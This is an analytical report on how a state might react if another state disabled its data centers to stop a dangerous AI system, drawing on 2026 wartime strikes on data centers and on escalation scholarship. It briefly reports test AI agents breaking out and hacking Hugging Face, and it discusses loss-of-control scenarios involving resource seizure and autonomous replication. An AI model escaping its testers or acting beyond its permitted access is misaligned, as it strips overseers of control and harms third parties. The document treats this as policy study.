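# How host states might perceive foreign disabling of their data centers

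## What a foreign takedown is and why states guard their data centers

An emergency takedown is the disabling of computing equipment to stop an AI system that is causing, or is about to cause, grave harm. It is a foreign takedown when one state, the acting state, carries it out or orders it against a data center in another, the host state. Sabotage is the disabling of a rival's equipment to weaken the rival. The host can see that machines have stopped, along with any public services, military work or intelligence work that ran on them, but it cannot directly observe the purpose, so it may conclude that an attack has begun.

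There is no public record of a state disabling a data center in another country to stop an AI system. Judgments about how a host would react therefore rest on analogy with wars, cyber operations, experiments and crisis exercises, and on facts about what data centers contain, who uses them, and what governments have promised to do when one fails.

### What the building holds and who uses it

The UK government's *Data centres*, a policy factsheet last updated in March 2026, defines a data center as a data hall, which houses the IT equipment, and the systems that support it: electricity supply, cooling and ventilation, physical security, and backup arrangements for failures. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), by two legal scholars at the US Military Academy, treats the data and applications as a further layer on top of the building and its machines. A dangerous AI system belongs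 to that top layer because it consists of software and model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its behavior. The equipment underneath may also serve other software.

AI work needs unusual equipment. Two scholars from the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, put the power draw of a rack of AI chips at over 100 kilowatts, against 5 to 15 for a rack of conventional processors. The largest AI systems increasingly occupy their own buildings. But the scholars also describe owners refitting many conventional centers to hold both kinds of chip, so an AI system and a payroll database can easily share a building.

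Several parties may have a stake in a single data center. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for the British Parliament, sorts the sector by use and ownership. In an enterprise data center, one organization owns the site and runs only its own work there. In a co-location center, a third party operates the building and rents out space. The big cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, build "hyperscale" centers and sell computing from them to customers who may never know which building they are using. AI data centers specialize in the heavy computing that AI development needs. A tenant is any government, company or other body whose work runs in the building, and tenants have customers of their own. The owner, the operator, the cloud provider and the tenant may be four different organizations, possibly from different countries.

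Governments share data centers with other customers partly because there are few suppliers. In Britain, ten operators earn 80 percent of the sector's revenue and control two-thirds of its live capacity, according to UK government figures. One failure can therefore disrupt many services. In July 2022, a heatwave knocked out two data centers that served a single hospital trust, taking down most clinical IT systems at three hospitals, along with related community services. A foreign takedown of the same two sites would have had the same effect on patients, however good the reason for it.

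### Loss of control, and why an outside state might act

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside human direction and its operators cannot readily stop it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, compared the definitions in use and found that they differ on, among other things, whether control can ever be regained. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for recovery, while an expert consensus statement from Singapore refers to systems with no clear path to regaining control. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction.

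An emergency takedown makes most sense in the bounded case, because an operator can deal with a deviation alone and a takedown comes too late once loss of control has become permanent. But the acting state would have to decide which case it faced while events were still unfolding. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organization RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI system has gained significant control over resources before anyone notices, which is a reason to act early, on thin evidence. Even an early takedown might not work, however, since they list autonomous replication among the warning signs, and disabling one site stops only the copies that run there.

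Milder incidents have already happened. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Miller's *Cyber security*, this is widely seen as the reason the House of Lords wrote AI agents into a British cyber security bill.

Another state might step in because the host, despite having its own police, courts and engineers, may not know about the danger, may not believe in it, or may lack the legal means to act. British politicians have debated the legal means in public. An amendment supported by 11 members of Parliament, which Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* covered in May 2026, would have let a minister order data centers to close if an AI system posed a catastrophic risk. Operators would have received as much notice as possible and could have challenged the order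 in the High Court. A peer, Lord Clement-Jones, tried again in September, arguing that ministers lacked a clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown. The government refused. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) quotes its spokesperson as saying that blocking models in the UK "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere." Ministers used this argument against a domestic switch and drew no conclusion about foreign ones, but a government that accepted the argument and took the danger seriously would sooner or later start to think about data centers abroad.

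### From a request to a strike

The mildest option for an acting state is to tell the operator what it has found and ask it to shut the system down. The request may carry some legal weight if the company also does business in the acting state. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described a proposed clause that would let the British government inspect and test AI companies located anywhere in the world. But the operator is also subject to the host state's law. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that host governments may have powers to make companies disclose data or alter their operations. An operator that receives a foreign request might well contact the host government before responding.

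The next kind of takedown is suspension by a provider, in which a cloud company, or another supplier on which the AI system depends, cuts off the tenant's service, perhaps on instructions from its home government. The provider may be able to close one account without affecting other tenants, but suspension still causes concern. In a survey by Proton, a European company that sells privacy services and so has an interest in the result, 74 percent of respondents worried about losing access to services. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* presents the figure as evidence of growing concern that the US government could switch off cloud services in Europe. A host with that worry may not regard a suspension as a commercial matter.

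In a network intrusion, the acting state's operatives enter the computer systems without permission and halt the AI system, or the machines it runs on, from inside. The building is undamaged and other tenants can in principle keep operating, but the host now has a foreign intruder in a facility it relies on. Cutting grid power may not stop the machines, because data centers keep generators and batteries for blackouts, but if the backup power also fails, every tenant goes offline. A physical strike is the most extreme option because it can kill people and destroy equipment that takes years to replace.

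This order ranks the means by how much force they involve, which is only a rough guide to harm. A careless intrusion that erased a hospital's records could do more lasting damage than an hour without electricity. But force does affect how much is still open to discussion afterwards, because a provider can restore an account the next morning but not a burned data hall.

### What designation as critical infrastructure changes

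Critical national infrastructure means facilities that a government has formally declared essential to the country's functioning or security. Cook explains in *Data centres given Critical National Infrastructure status in UK* that the British definition covers elements whose loss could seriously harm essential public services, national security, defense or the functioning of the state.

Britain added data centers to the list on 12 September 2024, the first addition since space and defense in 2015. The UK government's announcement, *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*, covered the buildings and the cloud companies that operate from them. The government promised a team of senior officials to watch for threats, coordination with the emergency services, and priority access to the security agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part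 of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Ministers also promised that if someone attacked a data center holding critical patient data, the government would intervene to limit the damage to essential services.

The label brought attention and help but imposed no duties on operators. In March 2026 the UK government acknowledged that data centers still faced no minimum requirements for cyber security or resilience. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which members of Parliament were still debating in late November 2026, is meant to fill that gap. It would cover data centers with a rated IT load of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if the owner runs only its own work there. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise them. According to Mondaq's legal briefing *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, operators would have to notify both Ofcom and the NCSC within 24 hours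 of learning of a serious incident and send a full report within 72 hours. They would also have to report prepositioning, in which an intruder gains and keeps access to a system in order to disrupt it later, even if no disruption follows. Ministers could also direct operators to take steps for national security, and these directions would override other legal requirements.

For a foreign takedown, who the operator must report to matters more than the fines. An operator whose data hall went dark after an intrusion would have one day to tell an agency that looks for hostile states in British networks, and its staff will naturally consider a hostile state early. Another clause in the bill could draw attention to a different cause. It would let the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, which would give officials a reason to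 ask whether a runaway system was responsible. How the clause would apply in practice is less clear. By Miller's account, the minister could not give an example of what it would capture when a colleague asked for one. Separately, the government announced in October 2026 that the NCSC and the AI Security Institute, the government's technical body for AI risk, were considering how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026).

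Other governments protect data centers in different ways. The EU's main cyber security law, the NIS2 Directive of 2022, lists data center and cloud providers under digital infrastructure, and the British bill covers data centers partly to match it, according to Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. In the United States, a presidential memorandum of April 2024 named sixteen critical sectors, including information technology, communications and the defense industrial base, but did not give data centers their own sector. China's State Council regulations of 2021 leave the authorities in each field to identify the networks and systems whose loss would seriously endanger national security or public welfare, so foreigners may be unable to tell whether a given Chinese site has protected status. Singapore passed a law on 7 October 2026 under which about two-thirds of its 70 data centers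 will need licenses, and The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules* reports that most major sites will also face incident-reporting duties like those of other critical operators.

If a foreign state disables a data center, ministers who have told the public that data centers are as important as water and energy will have to explain why it went down. That makes a quiet response harder, though it doesn't commit the government to a particular one.

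### Military and intelligence tenants

Armed forces rent cloud services from the same companies as everyone else. In December 2022 the US Department of Defense awarded its Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract, with a ceiling of $9 billion, to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, for cloud services at every level of classification. Providers keep the most secret work in separate facilities, so the contract does not prove that military and civilian data share a hall. Logistics data is more likely to share one, because armies have to exchange it with commercial carriers and so keep much of it on unclassified systems.

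Britain's planned rules suggest that the same kind of work takes place there, but they would also hide it. They exempt services that the intelligence agencies provide and services that handle "secret" or "top secret" data for the government. The exemption is sensible for security, but the regulator would not see the most sensitive tenants, and an acting state could not rely on public records to learn what else it was about to switch off. An attacker's claims are no more reliable. After Iran's drone strikes on Amazon sites in the Gulf in March 2026, Iranian state media said that the Bahrain site supported US military and intelligence operations, but this was a belligerent's justification and is not evidence of a contract.

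The law of armed conflict gives hosts a further reason to be nervous. The Lieber Institute's contributors point out that it recognizes no middle category between military objectives and civilian objects, so a data center that qualifies as a military objective loses its civilian status even if civilians still use it. A contract for military use can be enough to show intended use, even before the military starts using the site. Destroying the site must also offer a definite military advantage, which it may not do if the same data is stored in several other places. These rules govern targeting in war and do not authorize a peacetime takedown. But a host's officers also know the rules, and can infer that an enemy planning a war might want to disable the data center early.

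### State A and State B

Suppose State A discovers a dangerous AI system running on machines that a company rents in a data center in State B. Elsewhere in the building, B's defense ministry runs the software that tracks fuel, spare parts and ammunition for its army. A's analysts believe that the company has lost control of the AI system and that it will cause serious harm in A and other countries within hours or days. They may or may not know about the army's software.

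A has to decide whether to disable the AI system, and how. If it asks the operator first, it may lose the hours it has left to act. If it cuts the power, it stops both the AI system and B's military logistics. A narrower method might spare the logistics software, but only if A's information about the building is right. Doing nothing also has consequences, and if A's analysts are correct, B's own citizens may suffer some of them.

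A duty officer in B finds that the logistics system has stopped responding. The cause could be a cooling failure, a criminal gang, or a hostile state that wants B's army to be short of fuel next week. The officer has no reason to think of a company's AI system in the same building, and may never have heard of it. B's ministers will want to know within the hour whether to move their forces, but the outage is the only evidence anyone in B can give them.

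## How governments described attacks on data centers in 2026

In 2026, several countries lost data centers to foreign attacks. Iran hit sites in the Gulf, Russia hit sites in Ukraine, and Ukraine hit sites in Russia. The attackers used drones in wars that had already begun, so it was soon clear that the outages were not caused by technical faults such as cooling failures. The attackers gave reasons for choosing these buildings, and some of the targeted governments said publicly what they had lost and how they would respond.

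### Iran's strikes in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded with hundreds of drones and missiles, many of them aimed at neighboring states. On 1 March its drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A drone also damaged a third, in Bahrain, when it came down nearby. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis from later that month, could not establish whether Iran had aimed at the Bahrain site or at something else nearby.

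The strikes started fires and cut the power, and Amazon told customers that water from the fire-suppression systems had caused further damage. People in the UAE could not use banking and food-delivery apps, and the sites there were still not working normally on 11 March. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Amazon concluded in September that it could not recover data that customers had stored only at two of the facilities, although most customers had by then rebuilt their services elsewhere from backups.

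Iran gave two reasons for attacking data centers. State television said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked them "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Tehran also described the strikes as a response to American bombing of civilian sites in Iran, according to the Romanian news site Gândul's *Iranul vrea să atace cablurile de internet subacvatice și centrele de date*. The two reasons are in tension, because the first treats the data centers as part of the enemy's war effort, while the second would apply equally if they were entirely civilian.

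The first reason is also hard to defend under the law of armed conflict. According to Just Security, an attacker must establish that a site is a military objective before striking it. If there is doubt, the prevailing view is that the attacker must presume the site is civilian, but Iran in effect treated possible military use as sufficient. Amazon's cloud contract with the Pentagon does not by itself make a data center a military objective, because the particular building must serve the armed forces or be about to. The United States generally requires its cloud contractors to keep government data on American soil or on military premises, and there was no public evidence that any of the armies in the war used the Gulf sites. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, called the attacks likely war crimes.

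By September the UAE was reportedly reviewing its plans for Stargate UAE, a vast AI campus that Iran had threatened by name. This suggests that the strikes changed officials' views on where data centers can safely be built. It does not show how Emirati or Bahraini ministers understood the attack when it happened. Hosting an American company put them in an awkward position between the two belligerents.

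The reported strikes on data centers in Tehran are weaker evidence. Opinio Juris describes US and Israeli strikes on Tehran as a response to the Iranian attacks, but this does not establish which data centers were hit, what ran in them, or how Iran's government described the loss. The strikes are therefore a poor basis for conclusions about Iranian perceptions.

### Iran's list of targets

Iran later threatened many more companies than it had hit. In March the Revolutionary Guards published a list of possible targets that included Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud sites in Israel and several Gulf states. They also named 17 American companies and the Emirati AI company G42 in a Telegram post, according to UA.News' *Iran warns of possible attacks on regional data centers and cables*, which summarizes reporting by Al Jazeera. Such sites were listed as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure" (The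 Intercept, 2026). The label describes whole companies as hostile without specifying what any one building does.

The threats continued after a US–Iranian memorandum ended most of the fighting in June. On 11 October Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, warned that data centers, AI facilities and communications cables across the region could be destroyed if war resumed. Shafaq News' *Iran’s undersea cable threat raises risks for Iraq* reports that the editor of a hardline newspaper, who is the supreme leader's representative there, backed him a day later and called attacks on the cables a "legitimate right." Two unnamed Iranian security officials then told Reuters that a new attack on Iran would leave "no more red lines." One said the Gulf states should blame Washington for any damage to the cables.

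Alex Vatanka, an analyst at the Middle East Institute in Washington, says in The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* that Tehran wants Gulf governments and company executives to fear for their investments and press the American president to hold back. This is an outsider's interpretation, but it is consistent with the threats being conditional. If he is right, Iranian officials believe that Gulf governments value their data centers enough to change their diplomacy to keep them.

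### Russia's campaign against Ukrainian sites

Russian attacks had damaged Ukrainian communications before September, including a major Kyiv data center on 2 July, but a representative of a Ukrainian internet exchange told The Kyiv Independent, in *Russia's latest target*, that the strikes became systematic that month. A drone attack on 23 September disrupted internet service for around 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. The hosting company MiroHost said the attack destroyed the data center that held its Ukrainian equipment. Another provider lost a central traffic exchange, which also took down telephone services in two other regions. A separate drone strike on a site owned by the telecoms company Datagroup, in a business district of Kyiv, killed four people in the area, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*.

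Russia's Defense Ministry openly claimed many of these strikes and said nearly every site had a military purpose. It also claimed a strike on the server rooms of the company MKM Telecom without disclosing their location, according to Fakti.bg's *Moscow Reports Strikes on Oil Facilities and a Data Center in Ukraine*. The ministry's claims in the table come from reports by the Russian technology site CNews, *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026), by The Kyiv Independent, and by the state outlet Sputnik, *Russia Strikes Data Centers to Cripple Digital Backbone of Ukraine’s Military Command* (2026).

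| Site | When Russia struck | What Russia said the site did |
|---|---|---|
| De Novo, Kyiv | September | Processed intelligence for the armed forces |
| New-Telco, Kyiv | 23 September | Exchanged internet traffic for the Defense Ministry |
| United DC, Kyiv | 23 September | Gave the security agencies international communications |
| Parkovy, Kyiv | Late September | Processed and transmitted data for the army |
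| Vodafone and Omega Telecom, Kyiv | Late September | Supplied the armed forces with high-speed internet |
| Ukrsibbank, Kyiv | Early October | Collected, processed and stored intelligence |
| Regional center, Dnipro | 2 December | Gave the armed forces internet access to process intelligence and satellite images |

The Kyiv Independent noted that nobody could independently verify the claims about New-Telco and United DC. Some of the claims would prove little even if true, because any army that uses the internet will send traffic through commercial exchanges. A state that counts such traffic as a military purpose can find one in almost any large communications site. Just Security's analysis of the Gulf strikes applies a stricter standard, under which the site's contribution to military action must be actual and discernible.

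Two statements also suggest that the campaign was meant to do more than deny an army its satellite pictures. The ministry mockingly called it a "digital detox," according to *Центровете за данни*, on the Bulgarian site Таралеж. A retired Russian colonel told Sputnik that the strikes were meant to disrupt the infrastructure beneath the state, the military and the economy. He was not speaking for the government, but Sputnik is a state outlet and apparently published his account without playing down the civilian aims.

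Ukraine's government rejected the military description. Foreign Minister Andrii Sybiha said the data centers were critical civilian infrastructure that carried alerts about incoming missiles and drones. "It is not a military target," he said. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that for Russia "all ordinary life is simply a target" and called on other countries to respond. Both men focused on people who could not study, work or learn that a missile was coming, rather than on lost servers. They presented the strikes as part of a campaign against civilians that their audience already knew about.

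On 25 September, after a meeting with military leaders, Zelensky announced better protection for data centers and other critical communications sites. Ukraine's digital minister told Reuters that the country was moving digital infrastructure underground. Some companies moved their data abroad, as many others had done earlier. MiroHost said that 90 to 95 percent of its customers used equipment outside Ukraine and noticed no disruption.

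### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex, Sberbank and VK

Ukraine also attacked data centers in Russia. On 8 October a drone set fire to a data center at Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, that belongs to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Within days drones had hit two more Yandex sites, in Kaluga and Vladimir. By 18 October they had struck a data center that Sberbank, the country's largest bank, was building in the Saratov region, and one belonging to the social media company VK. The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* reports these strikes and describes them as retaliation.

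The disruption extended well beyond Yandex's own products. After the Sasovo strike, problems were reported on the websites of Russian Railways, a property listings company and the football club Spartak Moscow, and a state-owned bus company near Moscow could not sell tickets online. The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days* reports that one monitoring service logged 58,268 complaints in a day. Once drones had hit all three Yandex sites, the disruption spread to payments, taxis and food delivery. Sberbank said that the strike on its site had not affected operations.

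Russia suffered more partly because so many of its data centers were in one place. A former head of Yandex's Ukrainian business estimated that around 80 percent of them are in or near Moscow, within reach of Ukrainian drones. Russian law requires companies to keep certain kinds of data inside the country, and officials had pushed them toward domestic hosts. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) write more generally in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers may determine the risk to civilians in wartime.

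Zelensky did not explicitly claim the attacks. On the day of the Sasovo strike he said, "We always respond in mirror-like fashion," and pointed out that Russia had been hitting Ukrainian data centers. An unnamed senior official familiar with the operation told Politico that Ukraine had wanted to show the Russians that two could play this game, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă*. Politico also described the strikes as an attempt to disrupt military planning and communications.

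A claim that the Russian army used Yandex's servers would be about the data centers themselves and could in principle be checked, whereas a claim of retaliation rests on what Russia had done in Kyiv and needs no evidence about Yandex's tenants. The case of Sasovo is even less clear, because the data center stands in the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies the Russian defense industry. In *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*, the Kyiv Independent could not determine whether the drones were meant for the data center, the plant or both.

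Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) and CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) suggested a further motive, which was to weaken Russian AI. The strikes probably did have that effect, since Sasovo housed two of the three supercomputers on which Yandex developed its AI models, and their American chips will be hard to replace under sanctions. But this effect does not show that Ukraine struck for that reason, and Zelensky himself described the strikes as retaliation. They are the closest case in the 2026 record to one state disabling another's AI machines, though they were not an emergency takedown or, on Zelensky's account, an attempt to hold back a rival in AI.

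The Russian government's public response was calm. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Yandex was having difficulties, that the government was discussing them and that the company was strong and stable. He also said it was too early to judge whether users had lost money, according to *Кремъл потвърди, че ударената от украинците технологична компания "Яндекс" е зле*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа. In *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, a newsletter on military strategy, O'Brien takes this sort of reassurance as proof that Moscow was badly worried. He may be right, but the reassurance is weak evidence, since open alarm would have supported the same conclusion.

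Russia's actions are more informative than Peskov's tone. In late August, before the Yandex strikes, President Vladimir Putin signed a decree that lets the state take temporary control of critical infrastructure if its operators fail to protect it, including from drones. After the strikes, Russian businesses and the government discussed building data centers in "friendly" countries. Russia also kept attacking Ukrainian sites, including the one in Dnipro on 2 December. Russia's campaign had started before Ukraine's reprisals, so it is hard to say whether the reprisals prolonged it.

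### How much carries over to a host at peace

A government's public statements are a poor guide to what it believes. When Ukraine and Russia each lost important data centers to enemy drones, Ukraine had reason to stress the harm to civilians because it needed foreign help. Russia had reason to say that things were under control because it wanted to reassure its citizens and perhaps Yandex's investors. After an emergency takedown, a host government might likewise sound furious to appeal to its allies, or relaxed to buy time.

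Russia damaged a major Kyiv data center in July, but the reported Ukrainian strikes on Russian data centers came only in October, about two weeks after Russia had begun hitting such sites one after another. This timing may mean that Ukraine was responding to the repeated strikes and would have let a single incident pass. If so, that would be mildly encouraging for a state that planned to disable one building once. But the July damage may have been incidental to an attack on something else, or Ukraine may have had better uses for its drones that summer.

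A pro-war Russian blogger quoted by The Kyiv Independent claimed that Russia and Ukraine had both treated data centers as an informal red line, and that Putin removed Ukraine's restraint by crossing it. This is one blogger's opinion, and no official on either side confirmed it. If it were true, it would mean that two governments already at war still saw such attacks as a distinct escalation. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), warns more generally that strikes on data centers may widen a conflict and contribute to escalation.

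Retaliation also took unusually little extra effort for Ukraine, which was already sending drones at Russian refineries, ports and warehouses and could add Yandex to its targets. State B, at peace with State A, would have to start a new campaign to respond in kind, which is a strong reason to hesitate. On the other hand, Ukrainians had lived with Russian attacks for more than four years by the time the drones reached New-Telco. A country that had never suffered a foreign attack might find a single one far more shocking.

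All of these attacks used explosives, and in several the fires or blasts permanently destroyed equipment. They are therefore much better evidence of how a state would perceive a physical strike than of how it would perceive a cloud company suspending an account or an intruder halting one program. None of the attackers claimed to be protecting the country they hit. If A made that claim after its drones burned down the hall that held B's fuel and ammunition software, B's ministers would have to decide whether to believe it while fire crews were still at work.

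## The view that a host would see an attack

The most pessimistic view is that B's ministers would not believe A and would be right not to. People who hold this view argue that even a careful, well-advised government with B's information would have to treat the loss of an important data center as a possible act of war, because otherwise it would be relying on a foreign power's good intentions for the country's safety. Most of the scholarship behind the argument concerns radars, satellites and command posts, so the argument's strength depends largely on how closely a data center resembles them.

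### Why a careful government might assume the worst

B cannot observe why A stopped B's logistics system, and A's explanation is only limited evidence, because a state that wanted to cripple B's army would give the same explanation.

The two mistakes B could make would also do very different amounts of harm. Suppose B thinks the chance that an attack is under way is p, that staying calm before an attack would do it harm L, and that a false alarm would do it harm F. Going on alert is the better choice when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when p is greater than F / (F + L). If L is twenty times F, B should go on alert once it thinks the chance is above 1 in 21, or just under 5 percent. An unexplained outage in a building that serves the army could easily raise a nervous government's estimate above that.

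This reasoning supports caution much better than it supports revenge. A false alarm does little damage if B responds by recalling soldiers from leave, but it is ruinous if B fires missiles at a country that meant no harm. If a mistaken strike would harm B as much as an unanswered attack, F equals L, and B should not strike unless it thinks an attack is more likely than not. But A may not see B's alert as caution. A's satellites would show B's forces leaving their bases a few hours after A had disabled a data center, and A's generals would have their own reasons to prepare for the worst.

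B's leaders may also feel that they have no time to investigate. Perkovich and Levite (2017), in *Understanding Cyber Conflict*, write that the speed of cyberattacks may persuade security professionals to automate their defenses, and compare this with older government debates over letting commanders launch nuclear weapons without waiting for orders. The time pressure is probably weaker here than in the nuclear case. A missile from another continent arrives in about half an hour, but an army that loses its logistics software can probably work from telephones and paper for a day or two. The pressure would feel much stronger if A and B were already in a crisis.

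B's interpretation would also depend on what it lost, because wars often begin with attacks on the enemy's sensors and communications. American helicopters opened the air war against Iraq in January 1991 by destroying early-warning radars, and Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network about an hour before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. According to a study republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), Beijing regards "information superiority" as a prerequisite for using military force. If so, Chinese officers who lost a military computing site could readily interpret the loss as the start of a war, since they would expect to begin one the same way.

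Analysts have begun to see data centers as potential targets of attack. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) counts physical attacks and cyberattacks among the most acute threats to AI data centers and the national functions they support, and warns that the disruption could spread to other critical infrastructure. An official who has read reports like this one will think of an attack before considering that a foreign state might have disabled a data center to help.

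### The security dilemma

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, gave the classic account of the wider problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. The second state arms or goes on alert, the first takes this as proof of hostility, and both can end up worse off even though neither wanted a fight.

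Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defense, and on whether states can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defense. If defense is easier, a state can protect itself without frightening its neighbors much. If attack is easier and states can't tell the two apart, a situation Jervis called "doubly dangerous," even a state that wants only to be left alone has to arm early, and in a crisis it has a reason to strike first.

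The means of an emergency takedown seem to fit that description. A tool that halts a runaway AI system could also halt a logistics system, and A's operatives would train for either in much the same way. B might therefore feel threatened just from learning that A could disable its data centers.

But the dilemma is much weaker between friends. If Sweden disabled a data center in Denmark, people in Copenhagen would be angry and baffled, but few would expect an invasion. So the pessimistic view applies mainly to rivals, and even between rivals the dilemma alone doesn't explain why one outage should look like the start of a war.

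### Acton on systems with both nuclear and conventional uses

The most dangerous version of the misreading involves nuclear weapons. Scholarship on it goes back at least to Barry Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), which the Atlantic Council (2021) lists among the most important contributions. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) examines the systems that nuclear-armed states use to watch for attacks, gather intelligence and pass orders to their forces. Many of these systems are dual-use, serving both nuclear and conventional operations. An enemy might attack one to win a conventional battle and accidentally damage nuclear operations too.

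Russia's early-warning radars, for example, watch for incoming nuclear missiles, but they also track objects in space and so could help Russia shoot down satellites. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) suggests that the United States might strike the radars in a conventional war to protect its satellites, and that Russia could mistake the strike for the first step toward nuclear use. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning."

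Acton describes two other routes to nuclear war. In "crisis instability," a state fears that it will lose its nuclear forces unless it uses them quickly. The fear doesn't have to be correct. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton makes this point about Russian and Chinese worries over new American missiles. The second route, the "damage-limitation window," affects a state that plans to reduce the harm from a nuclear war by destroying enemy weapons before the enemy can fire them. If it is about to lose the systems it needs for this, it may feel it has to act now or give up the option. Acton thinks American damage-limitation operations against Russia or China would almost certainly fail, but that leaders might not fully understand this and could be reluctant to abandon them.

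Acton's argument applies to a data center if the host has nuclear weapons, its nuclear forces need work done there, and it has too little backup elsewhere to make up for the loss. That work could include relaying warnings or orders, or processing the satellite data behind them. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, writes that cost-cutting has reduced the redundancy of the American system since the Cold War, and that there is too little public information to judge the redundancy of the Russian and Chinese systems. He also thinks the danger would probably exist in a conflict between any two nuclear-armed states, though he has studied only conflicts between the United States and Russia or China.

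Acton's argument does not apply to most data centers. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and governments tend to keep their most secret work out of commercial buildings. The software that tracks fuel and ammunition for B's army is military, but B does not need it to detect a missile or order a launch. Losing it might make B fear a conventional attack, which is serious, but would not make B fear for its nuclear forces. Acton also writes about states that are already fighting each other, whereas A and B are at peace.

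A may not know which kind of building it is targeting. The Ploughshares article describes a similar problem with the DF-26, a Chinese missile that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. American forces might attack missiles they believed to be conventional and find out afterwards that they had destroyed nuclear weapons. A could make the same mistake with a data hall whose most sensitive tenant appears in no public record.

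### What governments have said they would treat as an attack

Russia's nuclear doctrine of November 2024 comes closest to Acton's case. Under one of its conditions, Russia might use nuclear weapons after an enemy action against critically important state or military facilities whose loss would disrupt a response by its nuclear forces. This condition depends on the effect of the action and makes no exception for good motives. A separate condition covers conventional aggression that critically threatens Russia's sovereignty or territorial integrity. This is a looser standard than in the 2020 version, which required a threat to the existence of the state.

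The United States made a similar threat in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which raised the possibility of a nuclear response to nonnuclear attacks on nuclear command and warning systems or on civilian populations and infrastructure. Acton considers the threat over command systems disproportionate and thinks adversaries may dismiss it as bluster, although he would welcome a milder statement that made them aware of the risk. The 2022 review said that nuclear weapons were needed to deter nuclear attacks and a narrow range of other high-consequence attacks, which it did not specify.

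NATO leaders agreed in 2014 that a cyberattack could lead them to invoke Article 5, the alliance's collective defense commitment, and that they would decide case by case. In 2021 they added that significant malicious cyber activities might together amount to an armed attack. A NATO country could therefore be more likely to treat an emergency takedown on its territory as part of an armed attack if it blamed A for other recent intrusions.

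China has promised since 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first at any time or under any circumstances. If it kept that promise, it would not answer the loss of a data center with nuclear weapons, but it could still respond with conventional weapons or a cyberattack. The promise is also less reassuring if China wrongly believes that a nuclear attack has started. Acton wrote in 2019 that China seemed to be considering whether to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, perhaps only during crises, instead of waiting for the first warheads to land. If China adopted that policy, an outage in its warning systems would become much more dangerous.

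None of these passages mentions data centers or dangerous AI. Governments keep them deliberately vague, because if the threshold were precise, an enemy would know how much it could do without being punished. The passages are therefore better evidence of what a host might feel entitled to do than of what it would do.

### The CNAS report on stopping a Chinese AI project

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, by the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes. The report comes unusually close to the question of a foreign takedown. It assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks, already exists or is about to, and considers how the United States and China would then compete. It suggests five ways AGI could affect the balance of power between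 them, including loss of control.

None of the report's nine recommendations is to bomb data centers. The relevant one is to run a scenario exercise on when and how Washington might intervene to prevent a Chinese AGI. Others are to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first, and to set up diplomatic channels on AI with allies and with China.

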